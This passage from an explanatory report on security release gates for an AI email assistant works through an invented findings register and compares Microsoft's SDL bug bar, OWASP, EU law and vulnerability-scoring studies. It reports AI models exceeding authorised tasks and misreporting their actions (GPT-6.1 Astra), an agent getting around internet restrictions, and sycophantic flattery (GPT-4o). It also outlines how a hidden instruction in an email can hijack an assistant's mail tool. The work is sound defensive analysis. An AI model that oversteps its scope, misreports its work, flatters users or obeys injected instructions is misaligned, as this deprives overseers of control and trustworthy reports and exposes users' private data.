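                count = count + 1

    if count is 0:
        return PASS
    else:
        return HOLD
```

The gate returns HOLD whenever evidence is missing. A simpler program that only counted rows marked "critical" and "open" would skip a finding with a blank severity, such as F1 before the grading step. It would also pass a version whose tests had crashed overnight and recorded nothing.

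The check on evidence for findings that are no longer open matters for F6 because its status rests on an engineer's analysis that the flawed code never runs. If the company can't produce that analysis for the version awaiting release, F6 counts as an open critical finding.

The program can't check the quality of the evidence. It would accept both a retest with three weak emails and a thorough one, so a person has to approve each change of status.

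### The gate on the invented register

The company applies the gate to the third release candidate, which asks the user to confirm every message to an outside address. Testers have covered all ten categories within the past 30 days, but nobody has retested F1, so it remains open. The company holds the release because there is still one open critical finding.

The developers then fix F2 by restricting the mail account to the mailbox of the person using the assistant. This produces a fourth release candidate. The results for the third no longer apply, so the testers repeat the required tests. The written criterion for closing F1 named the third candidate, so a tester changes the version number before the retest but keeps the threshold of no leaks in 300 attempts.

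No private text leaves the company in any of the 300 attempts. In 11 of them, the model still prepares a message to the attacker, but the employee declines to send it each time. F1 can close because it has met its threshold, although the model's underlying weakness remains.

If one attempt had succeeded, F1 would have gone back to "in repair" and the release would have stayed on hold. One success in 300 is a rate of about 0.3%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.6%, which is above the company's limit of 1%.

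For F2, a tester checks the account's settings and tries to use the account to open a colleague's mailbox. The mail server denies access. This test doesn't need 300 attempts, because the server applies the same permission rule every time. F2 closes too. A security reviewer confirms that the analysis of F6 still holds, since the fourth candidate has the same library and no new tools.

| Finding (invented) | Severity | Third candidate | Counts? | Fourth candidate | Counts? |
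|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, hidden instruction in an email | Critical | Fixed and awaiting retest | Yes | Closed | No |
| F2, access to every mailbox | High | In repair | No | Closed | No |
| F3, recited system prompt | Low | Risk accepted | No | Risk accepted | No |
| F4, no cap on a runaway task | Medium | In repair | No | In repair | No |
| F5, made-up leave figure | High | In repair | No | In repair | No |
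| F6, library with a published flaw | Critical | Not affected | No | Not affected | No |
| **Open critical findings** | | **1: hold** | | **0: pass** | |

Repairing F2 did not change the number of open critical findings, because F2 was never critical. The repair still matters to the release because if an attacker later finds an email that defeats the confirmation step, the theft will reach only one mailbox instead of the whole company's.

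### What the company releases still open

The fourth candidate passes with three open findings: F3, F4 and F5. The pass alone doesn't allow the manager to release it. F4 exceeds the company's limit of $50 for a task, and F5 exceeds the limit that the manager has since added for wrong answers about leave. Under the company's risk tolerance, only the chief operating officer can approve a release outside these limits. The decision might read:

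> Release candidate 4 has passed the gate with no open critical findings, and we are releasing it with three other findings open. Users can extract the system prompt (F3, low). Nothing caps the cost of a task (F4, medium), so an engineer will check for runaway tasks every evening. The assistant may invent leave figures (F5, high), so employees must check them against the policy page. I approve this exception to our limits for F4 and F5 until 15 January 2027.

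F4 and F5 keep the status "in repair" because the developers still intend to fix them. Employees should see the list in plain language before they use the assistant.

The company can also limit how many people are exposed to the open findings at first. Microsoft says that under its Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), it releases builds that have passed their reviews to larger and larger groups, called rings, starting with the development team. If the invented company started with 20 employees, it would probably learn how often F5 occurs in practice before all 500 could ask about their leave.

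### The origin of the rule in Microsoft's bug bar

Neither the AI RMF nor the OWASP list contains this gate. OWASP describes the 2026 list as a guide with explanations, attack scenarios and mitigations, not as a standard that a product can pass or fail. NHIMG says there is no universal standard for AI quality gates yet. A company that adopts the gate should therefore present it as its own rule.

Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which its own developers have had to follow since 2004, is a clear precedent for this gate. *Simplified Implementation of the Microsoft SDL* (Microsoft, 2010) describes a "bug bar", a severity threshold that applies to a whole software project. Its example bar requires an application to have no known vulnerabilities rated "critical" or "important" at release. The project team negotiates the bar at the start and a security advisor approves it. Nobody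 may relax it afterwards because, according to Microsoft, developers are unlikely to understand a threshold that keeps changing.

The bar works only if people grade flaws consistently. Sullivan (2010), in *Add a Security Bug Bar to Microsoft Team Foundation Server 2010*, explains that Microsoft previously used a scheme called DREAD, in which the person reporting a flaw scored five factors from 1 to 10 and averaged them. In his example, a developer gives a database flaw an average of 3.8, while a tester gives the same flaw a 10. Both base their damage scores on the fact that an attacker could read and alter the data, but the developer scores damage 5 and the tester scores it 10. The product's safety would then depend on which of them found the flaw.

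Microsoft replaced the averages with a table. The reporter selects the flaw's effect and scope, and the tracking software fills in the severity, which a team can raise but not lower. Sullivan points out that an attacker doesn't care whether the team found the flaw a week before its deadline. The invented company could copy this restriction for its own register, so that a developer with a deadline can't downgrade a critical finding to high by editing a field.

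Before release, a security advisor from outside the project team conducts a Final Security Review. The advisor examines the threat models, the output of the testing tools, requests for exceptions and the project's performance against the bug bar. The project can pass, pass with exceptions, or go to senior managers for a decision if the advisor and the team can't agree. *Phase 5*, Microsoft's 2012 guidance on the release stage, recommends starting the review four to six weeks before release because it may require code changes. A team that leaves out required documentation fails immediately, much as missing evidence leads to HOLD in the pseudocode.

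The review covers more than the invented gate, which counts only findings that somebody has already recorded. An advisor who reads a threat model might notice an attack nobody has tried.

### Where to set the threshold

Microsoft's documents set different release thresholds. The table applies each threshold to the fourth release candidate. In it, the company's high, medium and low ratings correspond to Microsoft's Important, Moderate and Low, and F3 to F5 count as vulnerabilities, though Microsoft might not classify them that way.

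| Rule | Threshold | Findings that would block the fourth candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Invented company | No open critical findings | None |
| Microsoft, 2010 example | No known critical or important vulnerabilities | F5 |
| Sullivan, on Microsoft's internal standard | Everything above Low fixed | F4, F5 |
| Microsoft, *Phase 5* | No known vulnerabilities of any of the four grades | F3, F4, F5 |
| Microsoft, current governance page | Critical and important vulnerabilities fixed within a set time | None, if F5 is within its deadline |

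The invented gate is more lenient than all three older rules. *Phase 5* is less absolute than it looks, because the same guidance lets a project pass with exceptions and fix the remaining issues in the next release. The current page gives its deadline rule only as an example, and a deadline may suit online services that developers update every week. A deadline alone doesn't prevent a release, so a company that wants a gate has to write one.

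A gate can also use required test results instead of a severity threshold. *OWASP LLM Security Testing Checklist (2026)*, an unofficial checklist despite its title, labels some tests as mandatory. A release must pass all of these and have no unresolved high or critical issues among the tests of the next priority. Each remaining medium issue must have an owner, a due date and a repair plan.

The fourth candidate would fail this checklist because of F3, a prompt leak that the reviewers graded low. One mandatory test requires that the model not disclose internal prompts, so the leak would hold the release. The candidate would also fail the mandatory test on token and request budgets because of F4. Mandatory tests are easy to automate and their results are hard to dispute, but they don't account for what the leaked prompt contains. Reviewers consider the contents when they grade severity, so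 the severity gate depends on their judgment.

The company chose zero critical findings because it expects always to have some open findings, and people would soon ignore a rule that it constantly broke. This is a reasonable argument against requiring zero open findings of any severity, but a weaker one against including high findings in the gate, since F5 is the only finding that would keep the fourth candidate from meeting that stricter rule.

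### Two European laws

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to make products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software, available "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" (Annex I, as reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements*, 2025). Annex I bases this requirement on the manufacturer's risk assessment and qualifies it with "where applicable".

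According to Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act*, the law came into force on 10 December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report certain vulnerabilities and incidents since 11 September 2026, but most of the rules, including the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities, apply only from 11 December 2027. Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act FAQ Legacy Products* adds that a product placed on the market before that date must meet the requirements only if the manufacturer substantially modifies it afterwards. The European Union planned guidance on what counts as a substantial modification. The definition matters for AI assistants because developers can replace the model in a product that otherwise looks the same.

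The invented company is releasing the assistant to its own employees, not selling it, so the law would probably not apply. If the company sold the assistant in the EU after December 2027, the legal requirement would differ from the gate in two ways. It has no severity threshold, so F4, a medium finding, could block a sale because an attacker could deliberately trigger a runaway task. It also covers only weaknesses that an attacker could exploit in practice, so F6 would not block a sale as long as the flawed code never runs, and neither would F5, which involves no attacker.

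F1 is harder to classify because, after the retest, the model still follows the hidden instruction in some attempts, but a confirmation step prevents the leak. If "exploitable" includes any chance that an attack will succeed, no company could sell an assistant that reads mail from strangers. The reference to the risk assessment presumably allows a more practical reading, but a manufacturer would need legal advice before relying on it.

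The EU AI Act applies a different test, and only to AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 9, the provider must reduce risks until the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk of the system, "is judged to be acceptable". The article sets no limit on the number or severity of findings. A system could pass the invented gate but fail this test if many medium risks added up to too much. A system blocked by the gate could still meet the test if the provider had good reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable.

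Article 9 also requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined beforehand. The threshold for F1, no leaks in 300 attempts, is one example. An assistant that summarises mail would probably not count as high-risk, but it could if the company intended it for ranking job applicants.

### Microsoft's Recall

Companies have held back AI products over security and safety, though they seldom publish the rule they applied. Recall is a Windows feature that regularly saves screenshots so that users can search for something they saw earlier. Microsoft announced it on 20 May 2024 and planned to include it in a new line of PCs on 18 June.

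Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, found that early versions of Recall stored the text from these images in an ordinary database. Malicious software running under the user's account could copy a searchable history of almost everything the user had viewed. On 7 June Microsoft promised to leave the feature off unless the user turned it on, and to add encryption and a sign-in check. On 13 June it removed Recall from the planned launch and said volunteers in its Windows Insider testing programme would try it first. Those tests began in November 2024, after Microsoft redesigned how Recall protects its data, and the general release began in April 2025.

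Microsoft cited its quality and security standards when it delayed Recall. It did not publish a severity for the flaw or say that Recall had failed a Final Security Review, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the bug bar influenced the decision. Public criticism came before the delay and may have been enough to cause it.

A gate on critical findings might not have stopped Recall, because what a gate can stop depends on the grading table as well as the threshold. Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)* grades the theft of information from a user's computer as Important at most, and reserves Critical on such a computer for attacks that let an outsider run code or gain privileges. A gate that also covered important findings could have blocked the release. Even then, a reviewer might have objected that malicious software already running under the user's account has crossed no new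 boundary.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for complex tasks with little human help, in October 2026. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that OpenAI shelved the release on 28 September because the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks and did not always disclose accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

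Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off behind the result. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The decision was separate from an incident on 20 September, in which an OpenAI agent using a different model got around restrictions on its internet access during training.

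Jain's remark implies that OpenAI had a standard for staying within scope and reporting honestly, but the threshold is not public. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than its predecessor in two unnamed safety evaluations. OpenAI may therefore have required a new model to be at least as safe as the previous one. Such a rule could block a model with no critical findings, or pass one that shares a serious flaw with its predecessor. OpenAI may equally have decided on other grounds, with the comparison as background.

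There is no evidence that OpenAI counted open critical findings. The term can be confusing because OpenAI also uses "critical" for a level of capability. Mint reports that OpenAI rated the earlier GPT-6 Astra critical for cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools the model could find new vulnerabilities and develop attacks on secure systems. OpenAI released that model anyway. The rating describes how much damage a model's abilities could do. A critical finding is a weakness that somebody has demonstrated in a particular system.

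### When a change requires a new run

The invented company runs the gate again for every new version. The program runs in seconds, so the main decision is which tests to repeat. NHIMG recommends testing again when data, prompts, policies or upstream components change.

| Change to the invented assistant | What the company repeats |
|---|---|
| A new model, or a new version of the same model | All required tests, including 300 attempts for F1 |
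| An edit to the system prompt | The regression tests, and the automatic check for secrets that F3 depends on |
| A new tool or wider permissions | The threat model, the tests for every category the tool affects, the retest of F1 and the analysis of F6 |
| A new library version | The analysis of F6 and the tests of any feature that uses the library |
| No change, but results over 30 days old | The tests with expired results |

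A small edit to the system prompt is the hardest of these changes to judge. Changing the date format probably doesn't affect F1, but the edit goes into the same context as the attacker's email, and nobody can prove from the wording alone that it has no effect. Running the regression tests is a compromise between ignoring the edit and repeating all 300 attempts.

For some changes, the company can reuse earlier test results. If the developers only correct a spelling mistake on the assistant's help page, which never enters the model's context, a security reviewer can record that the old results still apply to the new version. The reviewer should sign a separate record for each version. Otherwise, a series of small changes could produce a very different assistant that still relied on tests of the original.

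A new tool can also change the severity of an old finding. Under its severity rules for Windows, Microsoft gives a flaw the higher grade if it can combine with behaviour that works as designed to produce something worse. Suppose an outsider can make the invented assistant answer in rhyme. The finding is trivial while only one employee sees the answer, but much more serious once the assistant has a tool that publishes answers on the company's website. The reviewers should therefore recheck the grades of all open findings before they run the gate on a version with a new tool.

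Developers often make changes late in a project. Microsoft's SDL guidance requires one full round of security testing after the verification stage, because vulnerabilities may change during development. For the invented assistant, the developers should stop making changes before the final tests begin. If they fix one more bug the evening before release, they create a fifth candidate that the company has not tested.

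A supplier's change to a rented model is the easiest change to miss. The company should ask the supplier for a fixed model version and record its identifier. If the supplier doesn't offer one, the company can run the regression tests daily and treat an unexpected result as a sign that the model has changed. By then, employees may already be using the new model. The gate can hold only a version still awaiting release, so the company would have to rely on its incident plan and, for F1, on the switch that turns off the mail tool.

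## Can an assistant pass the gate and still be unsafe?

An assistant can pass the gate and still be unsafe. The fourth release candidate of the invented assistant passed with no open critical findings, although it could still make up leave figures (F5) and run up an unlimited bill (F4). The reviewers knew about those two problems. A release can also pass with weaknesses that nobody looked for, that someone graded too low, or that do serious damage only in combination.

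### The case for the gate

The gate's main advantage is that it is hard to bargain over. The company defined "critical" and "open" before the review began, so a manager facing a promised release date has little room to dispute whether F1, the hidden instruction in an email, is both. The manager and the security reviewer could argue much longer about whether the assistant's risk is acceptable. A junior tester who demonstrates a critical weakness can hold the release without having to persuade an executive. If the company wants to release anyway, the chief operating officer has to sign an exception.

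An auditor from outside the project can also rerun the gate using the register, the evidence and the written rules, and should get the same answer. Under NIST's MANAGE 1.1, by contrast, two people with the same evidence could reach different decisions.

The gate is also simple enough that developers can know months ahead which findings will stop a release. Most fixes for its weaknesses add a rule, which makes the gate harder to run and gives people more to argue about.

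### When nobody looked

If a release gate only counts findings, teams have an incentive to test less, because an extra week of testing may uncover a critical weakness and make them miss their release date.

The remedy is a coverage condition, such as the invented gate's requirement of a test or documented check for each OWASP category. The condition should also specify how much testing is required, because otherwise a tester could meet it for prompt injection with one clumsy email. For prompt injection, it could list the routes by which outside text reaches the model, such as mail, calendar invitations, shared files and web pages. It could also set a number of attempts for each route and the time a tester gets to adapt the attacks.

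The company can also estimate how many weaknesses its reviewers missed. Suppose two teams had examined the invented assistant separately, and one had found five weaknesses and the other four, with three in common. Together they would have found the six in the register. To estimate the total, the company can multiply the two counts and divide by the overlap, as ecologists do to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. This gives 5 × 4 ÷ 3, or about 6.7, so the teams probably missed about one weakness. If they had found only one weakness in common, the estimate would be 20, and the company should keep testing.

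The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find. But both teams tend to find the obvious weaknesses, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. With counts this small, the estimate could also be wrong by several findings in either direction. A second team costs about as much as the first, so the company might use one only before a major release.

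### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

A coverage condition can only require tests that somebody has thought of. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update had passed OpenAI's formal checks but turned out to be sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

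Before the launch, OpenAI tested the model on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the deployment tests measured sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time.

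Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but test results were good and users were happy. The testers' impression was OpenAI's only reason to withhold the update. OpenAI launched it and later described this as "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, so OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

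OpenAI had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. It then committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to acting on indirect measurements or testers' impressions even when the A/B results looked good.

OpenAI does not describe a gate that counts critical findings, so the case doesn't show such a gate failing. But a gate based on the OWASP categories would probably have passed the update, because the closest category is Misinformation, and a model can encourage a rash decision without saying anything false.

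The invented gate does allow for a tester's doubt, because it returns HOLD for any finding with a blank severity. A tester who thought the assistant felt wrong could report that without a severity, and the release would wait until a reviewer had looked into it. Some of these doubts will be unfounded and delay the release by a few days. The company could limit the delay by requiring a reviewer to grade each one, with reasons, within three working days. Accepting such reports makes the gate less simple, because an auditor can't recheck a tester's feeling the way they can recount findings.

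### Pressure to downgrade

Suppose F1 is the only finding blocking a release that the company has already announced. The finance director could, without lying, rescore the likely financial damage as minor. F1 would then drop from critical to high, and the release would pass the gate even though the assistant is as dangerous as before.

Independent grading makes it harder to pass the gate by downgrading findings. The person who grades a finding should have no deadline or bonus that depends on the release, and nobody else should be able to lower the grade. The register should log every grade change, with the old and new grades, the date, the reason and the approver's name. The company can attach all downgrades since the last release to the gate's result, so that whoever decides on the release sees them. If most of the downgrades date from the final week, that person should ask why.

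These measures have limits. An independent grader may still report to the executive who promised the release date, and a log won't include a weakness that a developer mentioned in conversation but nobody recorded.

For flaws in third-party software, the company relies on a published CVSS score, which someone outside the company assigns. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) reconstructed the scores that tens of thousands of flaws had 30 days after publication. For flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, organisations other than the NVD supplied the chosen score in 62.8% of cases. NIST has since said that the NVD will no longer routinely add its own score when the organisation that assigned the flaw's CVE number has supplied one. That organisation can be the software's maker, which may prefer a low score.

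An outside scorer is sometimes less cautious, though. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe CVE-2025-68613, which another provider had scored 9.9 a week after publication. By day 30, the NVD had scored it 8.8. A company that replaced the earlier score with the NVD's would have downgraded the flaw from critical to high. In March 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The NVD also scored EchoLeak lower than Microsoft did. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they support the invented company's rule of taking the higher score.

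Some downgrades are legitimate. Suppose the developers stop the mail tool from sending anything outside the company. The model may still follow a hidden instruction and distort a summary, but a tester who tries the mail tool, image addresses and other routes can't get any private text out. If the reviewers judge the remaining impact to be low, F1 becomes medium under the OWASP matrix.

A reviewer can tell an honest downgrade from a convenient one by asking what has changed in the assistant or the evidence since the first grade. Here the tool has changed and somebody has tested the result. Correcting a mistake also counts, such as finding that the inboxes never contained the contracts the reviewers had assumed were there. A second look that only makes the finding seem less serious doesn't count. Banning all downgrades would avoid these arguments, but developers would get no credit for limiting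 the damage an attack can do.

### Findings that combine

The gate counts findings one at a time, but an attacker can combine them. In the invented register, F1 is critical on its own. If F1 had originally been given the finance director's lower score, F1 and F2 would both have been rated high. With F6 marked "not affected" and the required tests complete, the first release candidate would have passed with no open critical findings. An outsider could then have used F1 to control the mail tool and read any mailbox in the company, because F2 is that the mail account has access to all of them.

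Ordinary software has the same problem. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a flaw scored 6.5 that attackers chain with others in ransomware campaigns is more dangerous in practice than an unexploited 9.8 in obscure software. Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 list also accounts for combinations, treating Hidden Context Exposure as an amplifier of other attacks.

Checking every combination of findings becomes impractical as their number grows. Six findings make 15 pairs and 57 combinations of two or more, while 20 findings make over a million. Reviewers can avoid most of this work by recording what an attacker needs to exploit each finding and what the attacker gains from it, then looking for cases where exploiting one finding gives the attacker what they need to exploit another.

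| Finding (invented) | What an attacker needs first | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| F1, hidden instruction in an email | An employee's email address | Influence over the assistant's next tool calls |
| F2, access to every mailbox | Influence over the mail tool | Mail from the whole company |
| F3, recited system prompt | An employee's access to the assistant | Guidance on tone and date formats |
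| F4, no cap on a runaway task | Influence over what the assistant does next | A large bill for the company |

F1 leads to both F2 and F4. The reviewers graded F4 medium assuming a single runaway task, but an outsider who emailed all 500 employees might start hundreds of such tasks in one morning. If each cost $200 before anyone stopped it, 500 tasks would cost $100,000.

When the reviewers find a chain like this, they should record it as a separate finding with its own severity. The finance director could hardly call the combined effect of F1 and F2 on profit minor. A score of 7 for financial damage would bring the business average back to at least 6.5, making the combined finding critical. The finding can close once a tester shows that either link is broken. For example, the developers could break the chain by restricting the mail account, even though F1 would remain open.

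This requires a meeting before each release and someone who can think like an attacker. It also covers only recorded findings, but changes that look harmless can combine to cause problems too, as happened in an update to GPT-4o. The update included several changes that had each looked beneficial, among them a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. A table of findings would not have included any of those changes, because nobody considered them weaknesses. A company therefore has to test the finished version as a whole.

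### A weakness that may never have a complete fix

If no one can eliminate prompt injection, a gate that treats it as critical seems to leave the company two bad choices. It can block every release, or it can redefine the finding until no critical findings are open.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published its position in David C's December 2025 post, where he describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that uses its own privileges to do something for somebody who doesn't have them. F1 fits this description because the sender of the email can't read the employee's inbox but the assistant can. Programmers can normally fix this flaw, but David C argues that they can't fully fix it in a language model.

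He writes that there is a good chance nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way they can SQL injection. His advice to limit what a successful attack can do doesn't depend on this prediction being certain. He says the people who own the risk need to know that no product will remove it, and he tells buyers to be wary of any vendor that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He also recommends logging failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, and the failed attempts can reveal the attack. Nobody reviews the invented assistant's mail log, so the company would miss that warning.

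OWASP's 2026 list has the same aim. When the model is fooled, in the words quoted by Invicti, "nothing important breaks."

The company can apply this advice by basing the release gate on the harmful outcome. In F1, a hidden instruction makes the assistant send private text outside. Developers can prevent the sending even if the model still follows the instruction, so F1 could close even though the model still prepared 11 messages to the attacker in the retest. The model's tendency to follow such instructions stayed in the notice of residual risks.

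A critic could call this the redefinition the objection predicts. It is legitimate if the company chose the outcome before the test, the outcome is the harm the company cares about, and the testers tried every known route to it. It would be an evasion if the company had first required the model to ignore hidden instructions and dropped that requirement after 11 failures.

The confirmation step is also weaker than it looks. One employee refused all 11 messages, but that is consistent with a true confirmation rate of up to about 24%, and a busier colleague might be less careful. A rule in ordinary code that let the assistant send only to approved addresses would not depend on anyone's attention, but employees could no longer use the assistant to write to a new customer until somebody approved the address.

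Some products can't limit the harm from a successful attack without losing their purpose. For example, an assistant might pay invoices from emails with no human approval and no limit on who can be paid. A hidden instruction in an invoice could redirect the money, and nothing outside the model would stop it. The gate would be working properly if it blocked that product permanently, in line with David C's advice on systems that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

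### Severity and exploitation

A gate on critical findings makes most sense if attackers tend to use critical flaws. Researchers have doubted this for years in ordinary software, where public records allow them to check. Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, proposed testing CVSS with the method that linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s. This method compares flaws that attackers exploited with similar flaws that they didn't. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) had already concluded that rules based only on the CVSS score may be inadequate. The score was more informative when combined with other evidence, such as whether criminals were selling an attack.

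Later studies compare CVSS with EPSS, a system for predicting exploitation. In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) present the third version of EPSS, which they helped to build. They measure coverage, the share of exploited flaws that a rule selects for repair, and efficiency, the share of selected flaws that attackers exploit.

In December 2022, repairing every flaw with a CVSS score of 9.1 or more would have fixed 33.5% of the flaws that attackers tried to use that month (coverage), and 6.1% of the repairs would have been of flaws with a recorded attack (efficiency). With the same number of repairs, choosing them by EPSS score would have given 90.4% coverage and 24.1% efficiency. Lowering the CVSS threshold to 7.0 would have raised coverage to 82.1%, but would have meant repairing 58.1% of all published flaws.

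*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a much less favourable assessment of EPSS. It studied 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024, 13 of which were in the KEV catalogue. Martinuz and Ceravolo selected the top 5% of flaws by each score and counted how many CISA added to the catalogue within the next 180 days.

| Study | Exploited flaws | Found by CVSS | Found by EPSS |
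|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobs and colleagues | Almost 8,000, attacked in December 2022 | 33.5%, at 9.1 or more | 90.4%, with equal effort |
| Koscinski and colleagues | 13, from Microsoft | 3, at 9.0 or more | 1, at 0.5 or more |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2025 flaws | 40 | 5, in the top 5% | 16, in the top 5% |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, early 2026 flaws | 11 | 4, in the top 5% | 3, in the top 5% |

The EPSS results differ partly because the studies counted different things. Jacobs and colleagues counted any attack recorded that month, including attacks on old flaws that criminals may have been using for years. Koscinski and colleagues also examined the whole KEV catalogue, using only EPSS scores from before CISA listed each flaw. Fewer than 20% of the 1,226 flaws had reached a score of 0.5 by then. EPSS therefore seems better at identifying flaws that attackers already use than at warning early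 of new ones.

Martinuz and Ceravolo's figures for CVSS depend heavily on how ties are broken. So many flaws scored 9.8 that publication date decided 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the 2025 list. Even the best choice among the tied flaws would have found only 9 of the 40 exploited flaws. For early 2026, a different choice among the tied flaws could have put EPSS ahead of CVSS. More than half of the exploited flaws in each period were on neither list. The top 5% is narrower than the whole critical band, so a gate on critical scores would have caught at least as many exploited flaws as the CVSS list, but it would have required many more repairs.

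Attackers often exploit flaws scored below critical. Of the 13 exploited Microsoft flaws, 10 would have passed a gate that blocks scores of 9.0 or higher, though 12 scored at least 7.0.

The argument is weaker against severity itself, which measures how bad exploitation would be. A company can reasonably block a release over a flaw that attackers probably won't use if exploitation would ruin the company. The studies also cover published flaws in ordinary software, whereas F1 to F5 have no CVE numbers, and nobody has comparable records for weaknesses in individual AI assistants. The OWASP matrix, which the company uses for those five, already includes likelihood, although reviewers estimate it by judgment.

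To help with library flaws such as F6, the gate could also count any flaw in the KEV catalogue that affects the assistant as critical, whatever its score. In December 2022 the catalogue held only 0.5% of published flaws, and attackers were using 53.2% of those, so few repairs would be wasted. The rule would still miss most of the flaws attackers use, because the catalogue listed only 5.9% of them.

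### Other rules on the same register

The company could replace its gate or add another rule to it. The table shows the result of each option for the fourth candidate, where F3, F4 and F5 are open, and for the hypothetical first candidate with F1 and F2 both graded high.

| Rule | Fourth candidate | First candidate, F1 and F2 both high |
|---|---|---|
| No open critical findings | Pass | Pass |
| No open critical or high findings | Hold, because of F5 | Hold |
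| SSVC decision tree | Depends on the company's table | Hold, if the table gives F1 or F2 an urgent priority |
| Exploit prediction | No useful result | No useful result |
| Staged release | Release to a small group | Release to a small group, with every mailbox exposed |
| Safety case | Depends on whether the reader accepts the argument about F5 | Probably hold |

A limit on high findings is the easiest to add, because the company already grades its findings. It would have stopped the first candidate even if nobody had noticed how F1 and F2 combined. But it would add delay, and reviewers would face pressure to downgrade findings from high to medium instead of from critical to high. It could also add a lot of work for third-party software, because many published flaws score 7.0 or more.

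Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree, in which a reviewer's answers to a few questions about a flaw lead to an action. *What is SSVC?*, from CERT/CC, a security coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, suggests four priorities. "Defer" means doing nothing for now, and "scheduled" means repairing the flaw in the normal course of work. "Out-of-cycle" means acting sooner than usual, with extra resources if necessary, and "immediate" is the most urgent. CISA has its own trees. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* describes one with four questions, each with two possible answers: whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether the affected system is publicly exposed, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much technical damage it does.

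The organisation can choose the priority for each combination of answers, so the table shows how much risk it accepts. CERT/CC accepts that two teams may treat the same flaw differently, as long as each documents its choice and applies it consistently. The invented company could give "immediate" priority to any attack that outsiders can automate and that exposes private mail. SSVC sets repair priorities, so the company would also need a release rule, such as blocking release while any finding marked "immediate" or "out-of-cycle" is open.

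Somebody has to write and maintain that table, and some questions don't suit findings like F5 that involve no attacker. The result can also depend heavily on one answer. Koscinski and colleagues applied an older CISA tree to the 13 exploited Microsoft flaws. All 13 received the most urgent priority when the researchers rated the effect on the organisation's mission and public well-being as high, compared with 8 when they rated it medium and none when they rated it low. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) found that SSVC separated the flaws in its dataset much less finely than numerical scores did. That matters more for ordering a long list of repairs than for deciding whether to release. CERT/CC has also drafted SSVC questions for AIVSS, which may suit findings like F1 better.

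EPSS exploit predictions are free, but they are more useful for deciding which library to update first than for gating a release. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, published by Empirical Security, the company that trains the model, reports that version 5 came out in June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 published flaws. On a scale where guessing scores about 0.025 and perfection scores 1, the company measured an improvement from 0.514 to 0.633. But EPSS can't score F1 to F5, because it covers only flaws with CVE numbers, and F6 can't do harm in this assistant. A gate based on EPSS would also need a threshold, and a score can cross it quickly. The estimate for CVE-2025-68613 rose from 3.5% to 63.8% in 23 days, so a version could pass one week and fail a few weeks later.

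A staged release goes to a few users first, so that any problems that got through the gate can be found while few people can be hurt. Someone has to monitor those first users, and there has to be a quick way to return to the old version. OpenAI had both for GPT-4o, but a faulty update still reached all its users within two days because the A/B test didn't measure the behaviour that went wrong.

A small first group also gives the company limited evidence. If 500 employees ask 3,000 questions about leave each year, 20 employees ask about 10 a month. At an error rate of 2%, there is an 82% chance that all 10 answers would be correct. To learn much about F5, the company would have to ask the group to test the assistant with questions about leave. A month without problems would be even weaker evidence about F1, because attackers may not know that the assistant exists. A small group wouldn't limit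 the damage from F2 either, since the mail account reaches all 500 mailboxes however few people use the assistant, and restoring the old version doesn't bring back mail that has already gone out.

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power and railways have long used safety cases. The invented company might first claim that outsiders can't use the assistant to obtain confidential text at more than the agreed rate. It would then have to argue that the testers had covered every route by which text could get out, that the mail account reaches only one mailbox, and that employees read messages before they confirm them. The evidence would include the retests and the account settings.

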